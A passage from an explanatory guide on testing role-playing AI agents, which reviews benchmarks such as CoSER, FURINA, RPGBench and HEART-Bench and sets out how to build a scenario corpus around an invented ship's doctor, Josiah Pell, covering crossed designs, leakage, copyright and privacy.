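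Peng and Chen also tried to make up for the missing name by adding personality information. They gave each model the character's four-letter type from the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test, and explained the letters. The type came from the model's in-character answers to a questionnaire, from an interview that another model rated, or from votes on a fan website. All three sources worked about equally well.

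They report that adding personality information consistently improved performance, but on CharacterEval most of the improvement came from GPT-4o. Its average score for consistency with the character rose from 2.801 to between 2.875 and 2.975, depending on the source of the information. Gemini's rose by at most 0.035, and Llama's fell slightly. On RoleAgentBench, the judge preferred replies with personality information more often than those without it, although most of Llama's comparisons were ties.

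GPT-4o's gains were also uneven. With the questionnaire type, its score for varied expression rose from 2.020 to 2.938 and its score for behaviour from 2.541 to 3.337, but empathy fell from 3.286 to 3.092 and accuracy of knowledge from 3.021 to 2.920. The personality information may mainly have made GPT-4o more theatrical. In one example from Gemini, Draco Malfoy "scoffs, crossing his arms" once the type is added. A line about personality is easy to add to Pell's profile, but the tester should check that it doesn't give him more gestures and less accurate medicine.

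### Comparing known and invented characters

Evaluators can test unfamiliar characters by disguising famous ones or inventing new ones. Jun and colleagues, who compared rankings on PersonaGym and CoSER, built a set of 211 characters that includes 102 invented ones. For these, they had a language model write stories about invented people and then summarised the stories. For the other 109, who come from 34 well-known works, they summarised fan-site pages. All the profiles use the same 28-field template and average roughly 550 to 620 words.

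The characters vary along three axes: known or invented, moral or immoral, and described in separate fields or in continuous prose. Across the five models, the changes in score were:

| Change | PersonaGym (1 to 5) | CoSER (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From known to invented | −0.07 to +0.01 | +1.70 to +4.53 |
| From fields to prose | −0.07 to +0.01 | −2.49 to +1.54 |
| From moral to immoral | −0.35 to −0.20 | −9.22 to −5.89 |

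Morality had by far the largest effect, and it was statistically significant for every model on both tests. This agrees with Yi and colleagues' results for villains. To see whether training contributes to the gap, Jun and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from before and after preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of reply that people prefer. Immoral characters scored 4.53 points lower on CoSER before this training and 7.63 points lower after it. The training therefore seems to widen a gap that already existed.

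Invented characters were at little disadvantage. On CoSER, they scored higher than known characters with all five models, although the difference was significant only for DeepSeek-v3.2. In a further experiment with three models, the known characters' advantage shrank or reversed as scenes grew from 6 to 24 turns. Jun and colleagues suggest that what a model has learned about the original story competes with what has happened in the scene. The judge could also contribute to this pattern, since it may detect more mistakes in familiar characters.

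Jun and colleagues stress that these results apply only to rich profiles, so memory may still be harmful when profiles are short. A 600-word profile leaves few gaps for memory to fill. A one-line profile would probably give a different result, because a model has far more to draw on when given "You are Sherlock Holmes" than when given "You are Josiah Pell, a ship's doctor". Testers should therefore use profiles as short as the ones users write.

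Invented characters can also be too easy to play if they are all dramatic, so a test set should include some ordinary, psychologically subtle people. *PersonaArena* (2026) found that models have more trouble with these than with dramatic characters. Stronger models, including GPT-5.1, kept the scene coherent but exaggerated one trait. For example, a shopper who should have hesitated thoughtfully cared only about his image.

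### Three kinds of shift in RPGBench

Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, studied users and conversations as well as characters. Their benchmark, RPGBench, has about 17,000 samples. Each contains a description of the user, a character, the conversation so far and a reference reply, and language models wrote most of the text. In the training data, English-speaking users talk to real people, such as the pianist Yiruma, for four turns. The tests then change one part:

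| Part changed | Unfamiliar version | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| User | German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean background | 4,860 |
| Character | Fictional, from literature, film, theatre or games | 5,934 |
| Conversation | Eight turns combined from two conversations, or a last question with a changed word or phrase | 1,340 |

In one of the rewritten questions, the user asks for advice on starting a poetry blog instead of a travel blog, a small change that should still lead to a different answer.

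The researchers fine-tuned eleven Qwen and Llama models on 5,274 familiar samples. Three LLM judges then compared the models' replies with reference replies. The more the test data differed from the training data, the more performance fell.

The size of these drops is uncertain because the familiar test set may consist of training samples. It has 2,637 samples, exactly half as many as the training set, and the published total of 17,408 matches the sum of the sets only if this one is left out. If the models had already seen the answers in training, every drop from familiar to unfamiliar looks larger than it should.

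### R-EMID, a measure of the drop

Li and colleagues also proposed a measure that doesn't need a judge, the reasoning-based effective mutual information difference (R-EMID). Mutual information, written *I*, is how much one thing reveals about another. The mutual information between input and reply is high if Pell's replies depend closely on who is speaking and what they have said, and zero if he gives everyone the same reply.

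Let *X* be the input, which consists of the user, the character and the conversation. A language model adds notes *R* on what a good reply should contain, and the two together are *X*ᵣ. The reference reply is *Y* and the tested model's reply is *Y*_θ. For familiar data *P*, the score is:

R-EMI(*P*) = *I*(*X*ᵣ; *Y*_θ) − *I*(*X*ᵣ; *Y*)

A score of zero means that the model's replies depend on the input as much as the references do, and a negative score means that they depend on it less. With *Q* as the unfamiliar data, the drop is:

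R-EMID = R-EMI(*P*) − R-EMI(*Q*)

After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's score fell by 0.321, from −0.052 on familiar data to −0.373 with Chinese users. Qwen3-4B's score fell by only 0.051, from −0.067 to −0.118.

To estimate mutual information, the researchers trained a separate model to calculate a reply's probability. They then compared each reply's probability given its own input with its probability given the inputs of other samples. The estimates correlated strongly with the judges' scores. However, the published prompt for writing the notes includes the reference reply, so the notes could give away the answer, although by definition they should depend only on the input. Mutual information also isn't the same as quality, because a model playing Pell could score well by reciting his profile to each passenger by name.

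Li and colleagues then derived an upper bound, meant to be the largest drop that a given shift could cause:

R-EMID ≤ √(2/3) × *Ĥ* × (√*D*ᵤ + √*D*ₐ + √*D*_d) + 8Δ^(1/4)

- *D*ᵤ, *D*ₐ and *D*_d measure how far the unfamiliar users, characters and dialogues differ from the familiar ones. Each is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of data have the same distribution.
- *Ĥ* is the greatest uncertainty about the reply for any input, adding the uncertainty in the reference replies to that in the model's. It is larger when many different replies are possible.
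- Δ limits how far the model's replies, taken as a whole, differ from the references on familiar and unfamiliar data combined.

The researchers admit that the bound is loose, meaning it can be much larger than the real drop. A bigger problem is that the real drop can also exceed the bound, because the proof treats users, characters and dialogues separately and leaves out how they combine. Suppose that in the training data sailors ask Pell about injuries and mothers ask about fevers, and in the test data they swap questions. The users, characters and questions each keep the same distribution, so all three *D* terms are zero, even though every combination is new.

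The published values are also hard to believe. They are all about 0.1, which would require Δ to be below 0.00000005. A Δ of 0.0001 would by itself add 0.8 to the bound, and a small model's replies surely differ from the references by more than that. The researchers may have rescaled some of the terms. The bounds are therefore best treated as a rough ranking of the shifts, not as a limit developers could rely on for safety.

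### How well the RPGBench findings hold up

Li and colleagues report that changing the user carries the greatest risk. For one version of Qwen3-4B, the bound was 0.112 to 0.115 for new users, 0.108 to 0.109 for new characters and about 0.101 for new conversations. These differences are small and partly follow from the formula, which gives a higher bound to data that looks more different.

The measured scores support the finding for Llama but not for Qwen. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B averaged −0.176 with new users and −0.059 with new characters, and did worst in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Qwen3-4B averaged −0.076 and −0.083, and did slightly better with German and Spanish users than with the familiar English ones. Llama's low scores may reflect a weak command of East Asian languages more than poor role-playing.

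RPGBench can't isolate the effect of any one difference between users because a new user background changes several things at once. The published examples differ in language, culture, length and format. The English-speaking user's description is five short sentences about paddle boarding and travel, while the German-speaking user's is several paragraphs in German about hobbies, values and habits, and the whole conversation is in German too.

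The researchers also compared ways of training the two models and found that only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better replies, helped fairly consistently. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in 16 of the 22 combinations of model and shift. The average score rose from −0.057 to −0.041 for Qwen and from −0.093 to −0.087 for Llama. Adding conversations written by a larger model gave mixed results.

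Reinforcement learning improved Llama's familiar score more than its unfamiliar ones, so the average drop between them grew from 0.045 to 0.057 even though the model improved overall. Evaluations should therefore always report a drop alongside the two scores used to calculate it.

Training the models to copy reasoning traces from the much larger Qwen3-235B lowered their average scores to −0.113 and −0.107, and adding reinforcement learning lowered them further. The best average scores, −0.026 and −0.058, came from a method in which the model developed its own reasoning during training. Copied reasoning, rather than reasoning in general, therefore seems to be the problem.

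All of these training comparisons used models with four or eight billion parameters. Li and colleagues started from versions without chat training, because chat models may already have learned role-play from unknown data. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the models are less like the ones companies deploy, so a developer would need to measure the drop again on the actual product.

### Separating language from culture

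Language can affect a model even when the user's culture plays no part. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) kept a set of general-knowledge questions in English and changed only the language of the persona instruction. Llama3-8B's accuracy was 0.524 with an English instruction and 0.249 with a Khmer one, about the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The model's weak Khmer and the mixture of two languages could both have contributed to the drop.

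A tester can separate the effects of the user's background and the language by varying one while keeping the other fixed. Pell could speak with a passenger from Liverpool and one from Hamburg, each in both English and German. The German conversations make sense in a German edition of the game, where everyone aboard speaks German by convention.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes consistency across languages from adherence to the user's persona. The two need separate scores because a model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language is consistent but does not reflect the user's persona.

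Translating a scene keeps its content the same, which helps isolate the effect of language. But *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) found that changing the nationality and language in an English template doesn't produce equivalent conversations. Accuracy was lower in languages other than English, perhaps because the dialogues contained weaker clinical clues or because the LLM judge was less consistent. Someone who speaks the language therefore needs to check each version.

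*WorldBench* (2026) avoids translation by writing each task for its own setting, with local names, currencies and documents, and shares only the scoring rules across settings. Such tasks are more realistic, but they may be harder in one language than in another. *PersonaFactory* (2026) combines the approaches by producing two versions of the same English conversations, one plainly translated and one that also adapts the user's style. Comparing an agent's results on the two versions would show how much they depend on the way people write.

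### Harder scenarios in five Asian languages

Lanobe, a benchmark from September 2026, covers Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, with 1,000 training and 500 test scenarios for each. In *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it to test a training method called AdvRole.

AdvRole trains two models in turn. One plays characters, and the other rewrites profiles and conversations to make them harder. The rewriter's reward is the player's average score on the original scenario minus its average on the rewritten one, so the rewriter learns to target the player's current weaknesses. AdvRole then adds the rewritten scenarios to the player's training data.

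The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way and compared it with the untrained model and with three other methods, of which CPO did best on average. The scores run from 0 to 10:

| Language | Untrained | CPO | AdvRole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.08 | 6.24 | 6.42 |
| Traditional Chinese | 5.21 | 5.38 | 5.55 |
| Japanese | 5.44 | 5.61 | 5.71 |
| Korean | 4.89 | 5.06 | 5.13 |
| Thai | 5.50 | 5.67 | 5.70 |

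AdvRole gained 0.34 points in both forms of Chinese but only 0.20 in Thai, where it barely beat CPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that targeted scenarios help less when the base model is weaker in the language.

The detailed results cast doubt on the whole table. CPO's gains over the untrained model are identical in all five languages: 0.20 for consistency with the character, 0.15 for coherence with the situation, 0.06 for language and 0.25 for initiative. The other two rival methods also have gains that repeat across the languages, though their numbers differ from CPO's, and AdvRole's own gains are identical in the two forms of Chinese. Independent tests on 500 scenarios per language would not agree to the hundredth of a point, so the table can't show how the methods compare in any language. A single model, Kimi-K2.6, also wrote the scenarios and judged the replies.

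Even if the figures were sound, they would show only how the models handle new scenarios, because the models had trained on all five languages. The paper's other experiments are more informative about harder scenarios. On CharacterEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.27 out of 5 after training without the rewriter, 3.37 with a fixed rewriter, and 3.43 with the full method. The researchers then tested models trained on CharacterEval on RAIDEN, another Chinese benchmark, without further training. AdvRole scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for the best competing method and 0.57 for the untrained model. This is modest evidence that the gains carry over to a new test in the same language.

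### Changing one factor at a time

A tester can measure generalisation in four steps:

1. Choose a familiar baseline, with characters, users and a language like those in the agent's tuning data but scenes that the developers held out.
2. Change one factor and keep everything else the same, including the length of the profile. Then restore it and change the next one.
3. Change several factors together, in the combinations that real users will bring.
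4. Report the familiar score, the unfamiliar score and the drop for each test.

Each type of change needs several examples, because a single new character or language may be unusually easy. When the character changes, some scenes have to change too, since a ship's cook wouldn't decide whether a patient is fit to work. The tester can keep the underlying demand the same by having the captain order the cook to serve spoiled meat.

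Suppose that the developers tuned Pell with English-speaking passengers and then got these invented results out of 100:

| Passenger | Language | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Liverpool | English | 80 | – |
| From Hamburg | English | 77 | 3 |
| From Liverpool | German | 72 | 8 |
| From Hamburg | German | 61 | 19 |

The middle rows show that the new background alone lowers the score by 3 points and the new language alone by 8. If these effects simply added up, changing both would lower the score by 11 points, but it falls by 19. Testing only the first and last rows would have revealed this drop without a clear cause. Changing only one factor at a time would have missed the extra 8-point loss, which affects the people most likely to use a German edition. If more scenes confirm this loss, the developers should start with the transcripts of the Hamburg passengers speaking German.

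## What a scenario corpus should contain

A scenario corpus is a collection of scenes for testing agents. To change one factor at a time, a tester needs to know exactly what each scene contains. If every scene has a written record in the same format, another tester can rerun it or change only the character or the language.

### The fields of one record

The record should keep the character and the scenario apart, so that the tester can put Josiah Pell in other scenes and other characters in his. The right behaviour depends on both. When Captain Reeve orders a sick sailor on deck, Pell should refuse, but an ambitious young surgeon might plausibly obey. The record therefore needs a part for each pairing of a character with a scenario. For Pell in the fever scene, it might read:

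| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Profile | Josiah Pell, full text, version 2 |
| | Point in the story | Ninth week at sea. Pell trusts Reeve and doesn't know that he hid a case of typhus. |
| Scenario | Demand | A superior orders the character to endanger someone in his care to save time. |
| | Setting | The sick bay of an emigrant ship in 1853, three hours before a storm |
| | Participants and motives | Reeve is three men short and wants Daniel Moss on deck by nightfall. Privately, he fears that the owners will blame him for a slow voyage. Moss has a fever and is afraid of losing his pay. |
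| | Triggering event | Reeve says, "There's weather coming and I'm three men short. Dose the boy and send him up." If Pell refuses, Reeve repeats the order once and gives his reason. |
| Pairing | Required behaviour | Keeps Moss below; stays respectful |
| | Forbidden behaviour | Sends Moss up to save time; uses medicine from after 1853; mentions the typhus case |
| | Permitted exception | May give way if Reeve shows that the ship will otherwise sink |
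| Whole record | Source | Written by the test team; no borrowed text; unpublished |
| | Language | English, not translated |
| | Difficulty | Intended: medium. Measured: blank until the pilot |
| | Use | Held out |

The point in the story determines what Pell can know and whom he trusts. In *FURINA*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that makes role-playing tests from scenes in books. They gave the same character different profiles at different points in the plot and marked parts of a profile as private. For Pell, the fatal amputation would be private, so a passenger who has just met him couldn't bring it up.

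The motives matter because they give the other characters a reason to push back. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran scenes from novels with and without the characters' motives. Without them, GPT-4o's average score fell from 59.95 to 56.34 out of 100, and four of the five other models in the comparison also did worse.

The triggering event has to call for the behaviour the tester wants to see. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CharacterBench*, point out that an open remark such as "You must have sacrificed a lot" reveals very little about a character. So for most of their measures, they took a fact from the profile or the conversation and wrote a message to bring it out. For example, they ask a character from seventeenth-century England about computers. If Reeve only remarked on the weather, Pell could give a good reply that showed nothing about his caution.

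Required and forbidden behaviour need separate entries because an agent can get better at one and worse at the other. Wu and colleagues found this when they turned on extended reasoning. Their scores compare each reply with one from GPT-4.1, and a model that tied every time would get 16.7 out of 100. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B rose from 14.80 to 27.27 in English and from 63.10 to 69.05 in Chinese. But in the Chinese part, all the Qwen3 models also hallucinated more with reasoning on, making more false statements about well-known characters and contradicting the supplied context more often when playing invented ones. The hallucination rates are indirect, since another model estimated them from signs of such errors in the judge's explanations. Still, if the record didn't list invention as a fault, a livelier Pell who invents a patient history could easily score higher overall.

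The corpus should record both the intended and the measured difficulty of each scene. The tester can set the intended difficulty before the test by varying how hard the other characters push. For example, Reeve might ask once, repeat the order with a reason, or threaten Pell's post. The measured difficulty comes from the results, but using it to choose scenes can distort a test. Wu and colleagues kept a turn as a test item only if one of the models that generated the dialogues had beaten GPT-4.1 there. This ensured that GPT-4.1 could be beaten on every item, but the selected turns can't show how often agents fail in ordinary conversation. Several of the generating models were also tested, and they may have an advantage on turns selected partly because they had done well.

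The source entry should name the author of each part, including any language model. For *HEART-Bench*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three families of models draft the correct answers, and experts chose and edited the best drafts. Gemini drafted 497 of the 673 answers, and Gemini models then came first on the test. Because the researchers had recorded which model drafted each answer, they could check whether the test favoured Gemini. The Gemini models led by 18.0 points on answers drafted by Claude or GPT. Their lead was 3.7 points larger on answers drafted by Gemini, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

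### How four corpora get their scenarios

For CoSER, Wang and colleagues took 771 novels and other well-known books from a Goodreads list and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the conversations. The speech comes from the books, but the model inferred some of the actions and thoughts. Each conversation has a setting and the characters' motives, which makes CoSER the closest of the four to the record above, but it has no list of required behaviour. The judge partly compares the agent's conversation with the original, so a choice that suits the character could lose marks because the book's author chose something else.

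FURINA also starts from books, 80 in Chinese and 100 in English, which yielded 6,556 scene fragments. The tool places a test character in another character's scene and simulates a conversation. Wu and colleagues used it to build a benchmark with 20 test characters, 10 established and 10 invented. This gives each character many scenes, but the characters don't always belong in them.

CharacterBench draws its dialogues from four sources: people playing both parts, people talking with a model, literature, and two models talking to each other. The agent writes one reply at the end of a dialogue. The corpus has far more kinds of character than a set of novels, but it rarely shows how the same character behaves in different scenarios. The human role-play, for instance, has 2,485 characters in 3,269 dialogues, or about 1.3 dialogues per character.

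HEART-Bench has only 11 characters, but they all face the same 64 scenarios. Psychology experts outlined the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 expanded them. In one, a pupil is about to present a group project when a classmate arrives, having left the model they built on the bus. The classmate begs the pupil to blame the cleaners, and the teacher walks in and asks where the model is. The scenario doesn't describe the pupil's personality, so any of the characters can take the part at that age. However, the language model being tested picks the character's response from four options instead of acting out the scene.

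| Corpus | Size | Source of scenarios | Average turns | Languages | Same character in many scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FURINA | 20 test characters, 1,494 conversations | 180 books, with simulated dialogue | 20 | Chinese, English | Yes, about 75 conversations each |
| HEART-Bench | 11 characters, 64 scenarios, 673 questions | Experts' outlines, expanded by a model | 1 | English | Yes, nearly all 64 |
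| CoSER | 17,966 characters, 29,798 conversations | 771 books | 13 | English in the published examples | Often for major characters, but only within their own book |
| CharacterBench | 3,956 characters, 13,162 dialogues | People, models and literature | 11 | Chinese, with an English translation | Rarely, except for 77 characters from literature |

The figure of 1,494 conversations is the sum of FURINA's separate counts for the two languages, but the paper's text gives 1,459. RPGBench and Lanobe cover more languages than any of these four.

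### Why characters and scenarios should cross

Suppose that Pell scores 60 in the fever scene and a ship's cook scores 80 in a scene about a stolen cheese. The cook may be easier to play, or the scenario may be easier. If each character has his own scene, the tester can't tell which explanation is right, however many runs there are. The tester has to put both characters in the same scenarios. If the cook scores 62 when the captain orders him to serve spoiled meat, and Pell scores 78 when he finds the thief, then the order from a superior is the hard part and the two characters are about equally difficult.

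This problem also affects comparisons between groups of characters. Jun and colleagues, who found that models play immoral characters less well, had a language model write scenes tailored to the characters of each story. They used three scenes per story to reduce the influence of any one. But scenes written for villains may be harder than scenes written for heroes, whichever model plays them. Some evidence suggests that the characters themselves account for much of the gap. When the researchers rewrote moral characters as immoral ones, the scores of two models on CoSER fell by about 20 points.

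Crossing also lets a tester check that an agent is responding to its character at all. In HEART-Bench, the wrong options are the answers of other characters to the same scenario, so a model can't succeed by picking the only sensible reaction. The models don't see a personality profile and have to work out the character from memories of his or her life. Peng and colleagues swapped these memories on a set of 176 questions and averaged the accuracy of 16 models:

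| Memories supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The character's own, chosen for this scenario | 42.6% |
| The character's own, chosen for another scenario at the same stage of life | 37.1% |
| Another character's, chosen for this scenario | 23.5% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. Knowing the right character therefore helped much more than knowing about the right kind of situation. The researchers could make the last comparison only because every character faced the same scenarios.

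### A design with 240 pairs

Putting 30 characters in 60 scenarios gives 1,800 pairs, and somebody has to write the required and forbidden behaviour for each one. That is more than most teams can write. A partly crossed design is a reasonable compromise. Each character appears in 8 scenarios and each scenario takes 4 characters, which makes 30 × 8 = 60 × 4 = 240 pairs. The four characters in a scenario all play the same part, in separate runs.

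A given pair of characters shares fewer than one scenario on average. Each scenario contains 6 pairs, so the 60 scenarios contain 360, while 30 characters form 435 possible pairs. The design is therefore poor at showing whether Pell is harder to play than the cook. It is much better at comparing models, because every model plays all 240 combinations of character and scenario. The tester should also check that shared scenarios link all the characters, directly or through other characters. If sailors only appear with sailors and wizards only with wizards, the tester can't tell whether a difference in scores between the two groups comes from the characters or the scenarios.

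Now suppose that the developers hold back 6 characters and 12 scenarios from training and tuning. If chance decided the pairings, only about 10 of the 240 pairs would combine a new character with a new scenario. It is better to plan for this by giving each new character 4 new scenarios and 4 familiar ones, and each familiar character 1 new scenario and 7 familiar ones:

| Character | Scenario | Pairs | Use |
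|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 144 | Training and tuning |
| Familiar | Familiar | 24 | Baseline, in combinations that the developers haven't used |
| New | Familiar | 24 | Generalisation to new characters |
| Familiar | New | 24 | Generalisation to new scenarios |
| New | New | 24 | Generalisation to both at once |

The baseline needs its own pairs. Comparing the new pairs with the 144 used for tuning would exaggerate the drop, as may have happened with RPGBench.

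Which of the last three rows matters most depends on the product. A game studio that keeps its cast but adds chapters should care most about familiar characters in new scenarios. A language school that adds new partners to the same few role-plays needs the result for new characters in familiar scenarios. Companion apps, where users invent both characters and scenarios, need the last row. Each result for new characters depends on only 6 characters, however many pairs they appear in.

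Corpora built from books can't produce all three results, because every scene belongs to its own book and a new character can't be tested in a familiar scene. The CoSER test has 100 conversations from books used in training, which test familiar characters in new scenes, and 100 from other books, which test new characters in new scenes. Half of CharacterBench's 3,250 test samples feature characters absent from its training portion, but the benchmark doesn't divide its scenarios in the same way.

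### Checking that the character fits the scene

Crossing produces some strange pairs. In FURINA's example, Miles Ryan, a widowed sheriff from present-day North Carolina, is aboard the whaling ship from *Moby-Dick* during a storm. He never asks how he got there. He tells the mates that everyone chases their own white whale, and one of them twice addresses him as captain. In one of GPT-4.1's alternative replies, he glances at his young son, who isn't on the ship. The conversation is atmospheric, but it is hard to say how a modern sheriff should be portrayed here, and therefore what a judge should reward.

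Every model in FURINA did better with established characters than with invented ones, by as much as 19 points for DeepSeek-R1 in English. Jun and colleagues found almost no such gap when both kinds had rich profiles. Poor fit between characters and scenes may explain part of the gap in FURINA. Its invented characters include a seven-foot crystalline being that communicates in images and a fugitive who can't feel emotion. Apart from being unfamiliar, these may be hard to play in scenes borrowed from ordinary novels. FURINA also has only five characters of each kind in each language.

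In HEART-Bench, three experts checked all 704 pairs. They could flag a pair only if a conflict made a meaningful response impossible, and a senior expert then decided whether to drop it. This removed 31 pairs, or about 4 per cent. The rule is deliberately narrow because discomfort, such as an introvert's at a party, is a good reason to keep a pair.

For a corpus with a wider range of settings, the reviewers could ask:

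- Could the character be in this place at this time?
- Does the character have the knowledge and authority that the choice requires?
- Does the scene still test the same demand for this character?

A pair that fails the first or second question may only need different surface details. For instance, the scenario could give the cook spoiled meat to deal with instead of a patient. The reviewers should finish before anyone runs a model, as with the sorting of a character's behaviour. They should also check which pairs they discarded. If most of those involve children, for example, the corpus now provides little evidence about how agents play children.

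Some users enjoy putting characters in settings where they don't belong, such as a sheriff on a whaling ship. If a product allows this, its test should include such scenes, and the record for each must specify whether the character accepts the new world or is baffled by it.

### Coverage and realism

Designers can build a corpus to cover every important kind of situation or to resemble what users actually do. These goals conflict because important situations are often rare.

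For coverage, a builder needs a list of ways in which situations differ. Peng and colleagues used DIAMONDS, a set of eight features from personality psychology. Two psychology researchers rated each scenario on each feature from 1, not present, to 7, strongly present:

| Feature | The situation involves | Scenarios rated 5 or higher, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Work, obligations or important decisions | 29 |
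| Intellect | Learning or careful reasoning | 21 |
| Adversity | Threats, criticism or blame | 36 |
| Mating | Romance or sexual interest | 7 |
| Positivity | Pleasure or reward | 4 |
| Negativity | Stress, frustration or sadness | 62 |
| Deception | Dishonesty or mistrust | 28 |
| Sociality | Conversation and relationships | 29 |

Nearly all of the scenarios are rated unpleasant and only four are rated clearly pleasant, an imbalance that would be easy to miss when reading them one by one. Peng and colleagues intended the uneven coverage, since conflict forces a decision. But a character also shows himself when things go well. A corpus for Pell should include the morning when Moss's fever breaks, and a corpus for a companion app needs many scenes in which nothing is wrong.

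The range of characters matters too. Zhou and colleagues had people talk with ten models for at least 20 turns each and rate them, and compared the resulting ranking with those from three benchmarks. CharacterBench's ranking matched the human one well for fictional characters (rank correlation 0.83) and less well for other kinds, such as celebrities and friends (0.53). For CharacterEval, which has only fictional characters, the correlations were 0.19 for fictional characters and −0.34 for other kinds. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the figures for other kinds of character are very uncertain, but they give developers of companion apps a reason not to rely on a corpus of only fictional characters.

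A realistic corpus needs a sample of real use, or at least a good estimate of how often each kind of scene occurs. A random sample alone can miss rare cases. If 2 per cent of conversations involve an emergency, a random set of 60 has a 30 per cent chance of containing none. Developers can choose scenes for coverage and then weight the results by frequency. Suppose an agent averages 80 in everyday scenes, which make up 90 per cent of use, and 50 in quarrels, which make up the rest. In a corpus with equal numbers of each, its plain average is 65, while its weighted average is 77, which better reflects typical use. Developers should report the quarrel score separately because it shows where the agent needs improvement.

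### Near-duplicates

Language models can write hundreds of scenarios in an hour, but many will be the same scene with different surface details. These near-duplicates make a corpus look larger than it is, and they undermine held-out tests if one version is in the training set and another is in the test set. Chen and colleagues warn that data from language models can be biased and uneven in quality, and recommend that people review it.

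Software can find only some of the scenarios that test the same thing. For the characters' memories, Peng and colleagues used a filter that compares the words two texts share, gives more weight to rare words, and flags pairs with a similarity above 0.85. This would catch a fever scene that a model had lightly reworded. It would probably miss a scene in which a mine owner wants an injured boy back underground before the inspector arrives, although that scene tests the same thing as Pell's. The demand field makes such pairs easier to spot, because a reviewer can sort the corpus by demand and read similar scenes side by side.

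Deliberate variants, like those in the police study, can still be useful. They should share a group label, and the whole group should go into either the training set or the test set.

The builder should also split books into training and test sets by series, because a split by title could put the same character, such as Harry Potter, in both. FURINA's list of 100 English books includes all seven Harry Potter novels and lists *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice. Its Chinese list has nine volumes of Sherlock Holmes and eight of one tomb-robbing series.

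### Leakage into training data

Once a corpus is public, other developers will train on it. *OSPD* (2026) describes a training set that starts from all 17,966 CoSER characters and keeps 8,932 of them. Wang and colleagues had left a tenth of the CoSER books out of their own training so that half of the test would feature new characters. A training set drawn from the full collection probably includes many of those characters, so both halves of the test may contain characters the model was trained on. By contrast, *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains only on the training books, and tests 100 conversations from those books separately from 100 from unseen books.

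Training on part of a benchmark also makes the rest of it easier. In *Character-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 650 random samples from CharacterBench, then tested them on CharacterBench and on SocialBench, which measures social skills. If the samples were drawn from all of CharacterBench, they would include about 92 test samples on average, since 3,250 of its 22,859 samples are for testing. If they were drawn only from the training portion, they would include none, but the models would still learn the format, and half of the test samples would feature characters from the training portion. SocialBench is the better test of whether the improvement carries over, because the models hadn't trained on it.

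A split also protects only against training that the developers control. A book that CoSER holds out may still be in the base model's original training data, as popular novels often are. Leakage can also happen without any training. If developers read the transcripts from a held-out scene and rewrite the prompt to fix what they saw, the scene has become tuning material, and the record's "use" field should be changed that day.

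### Copyright and private conversations

CoSER and FURINA both contain dialogue from novels that are still in copyright. Their creators release the data for research without the full books, and ask anyone who builds on it to get permission where necessary. Omitting the full text doesn't resolve the copyright question for other users, because the scenes still contain the novelists' dialogue and the rules differ between countries. Wu and colleagues advise companies to build their own collections of scenes.

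Books out of copyright avoid most copyright problems, but training data tends to cover the famous ones well. Paying writers for new scenes is the safest way to avoid both problems, but it costs the most. For borrowed material, the source field should state the edition, the licence and how much of the original wording remains.

Logs of real users' role-play are the most realistic source, and the most sensitive. People tell AI companions about their illnesses, marriages and sexual fantasies, often without expecting a stranger to read the conversation. Removing names isn't enough, since the story itself may identify someone. Developers should get the user's consent before turning a conversation into a test scene, and should send it to another company's model to rewrite or judge only if the user has agreed to that too.

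The developer can often use counts from users' conversations instead of the conversations themselves. A small authorised team can count how often users start a quarrel, change the setting or ask for comfort, and writers can then create new scenes in those proportions. These scenes lack the odd phrasing and abrupt turns of real users, but a few volunteers who share their conversations can supply some of that.

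### Fixed or renewed scenarios

A fixed public set lets different teams test their models on the same scenes and check each other's work. But the scenes can leak into training data and become outdated, and using the same scenes doesn't guarantee comparable scores. *ACTOR* (2026) used the CoSER test in November 2026 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, whereas Wang and colleagues had used GPT-4o. The paper therefore compares its models only with one another, not with the 2025 scores. Comparing results over time requires the same judge, prompts and settings as well as the same scenes.

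Instead of reusing a fixed set of scenarios, a team can generate new ones for every test with a tool like FURINA's. Developers can't have trained their models on the new scenes, and a studio can request the exact characters in its game. But each new set will be somewhat easier or harder than the last. The scenes may also share the patterns of the model that wrote them, and they go unchecked unless the team pays for a review each time.

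Running an older model on both sets of scenarios can correct for the change in difficulty. Suppose last year's model scored 70 on the old scenarios and scores 64 on the new ones. If this year's model scores 68 on the new scenarios, it is 4 points better on the same material, even though its score is lower than last year's 70. It is better to run several older models than one, because a single model might happen to be bad at the new scenarios.

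A mixture of public and private scenarios will work best for most developers. They can use the public set to compare their agent with others and the private set to decide whether to release it. In a private set of 60 scenarios, they might replace 15 at each round and keep the other 45 so that they can compare results between rounds. The retired scenarios can become training material or public examples. The provider of any hosted model that plays or judges a private scenario receives the scenario's text, so developers should check before the first run whether each provider may keep that text or train on it.

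## Running the conversations

Once the scenarios are written, the tester has to decide who supplies the other side of each conversation. The agent can continue a fixed dialogue, as in CharacterEval, or talk with a simulated user that plays Captain Reeve and responds to what Pell says.

### Fixed dialogues and simulated users

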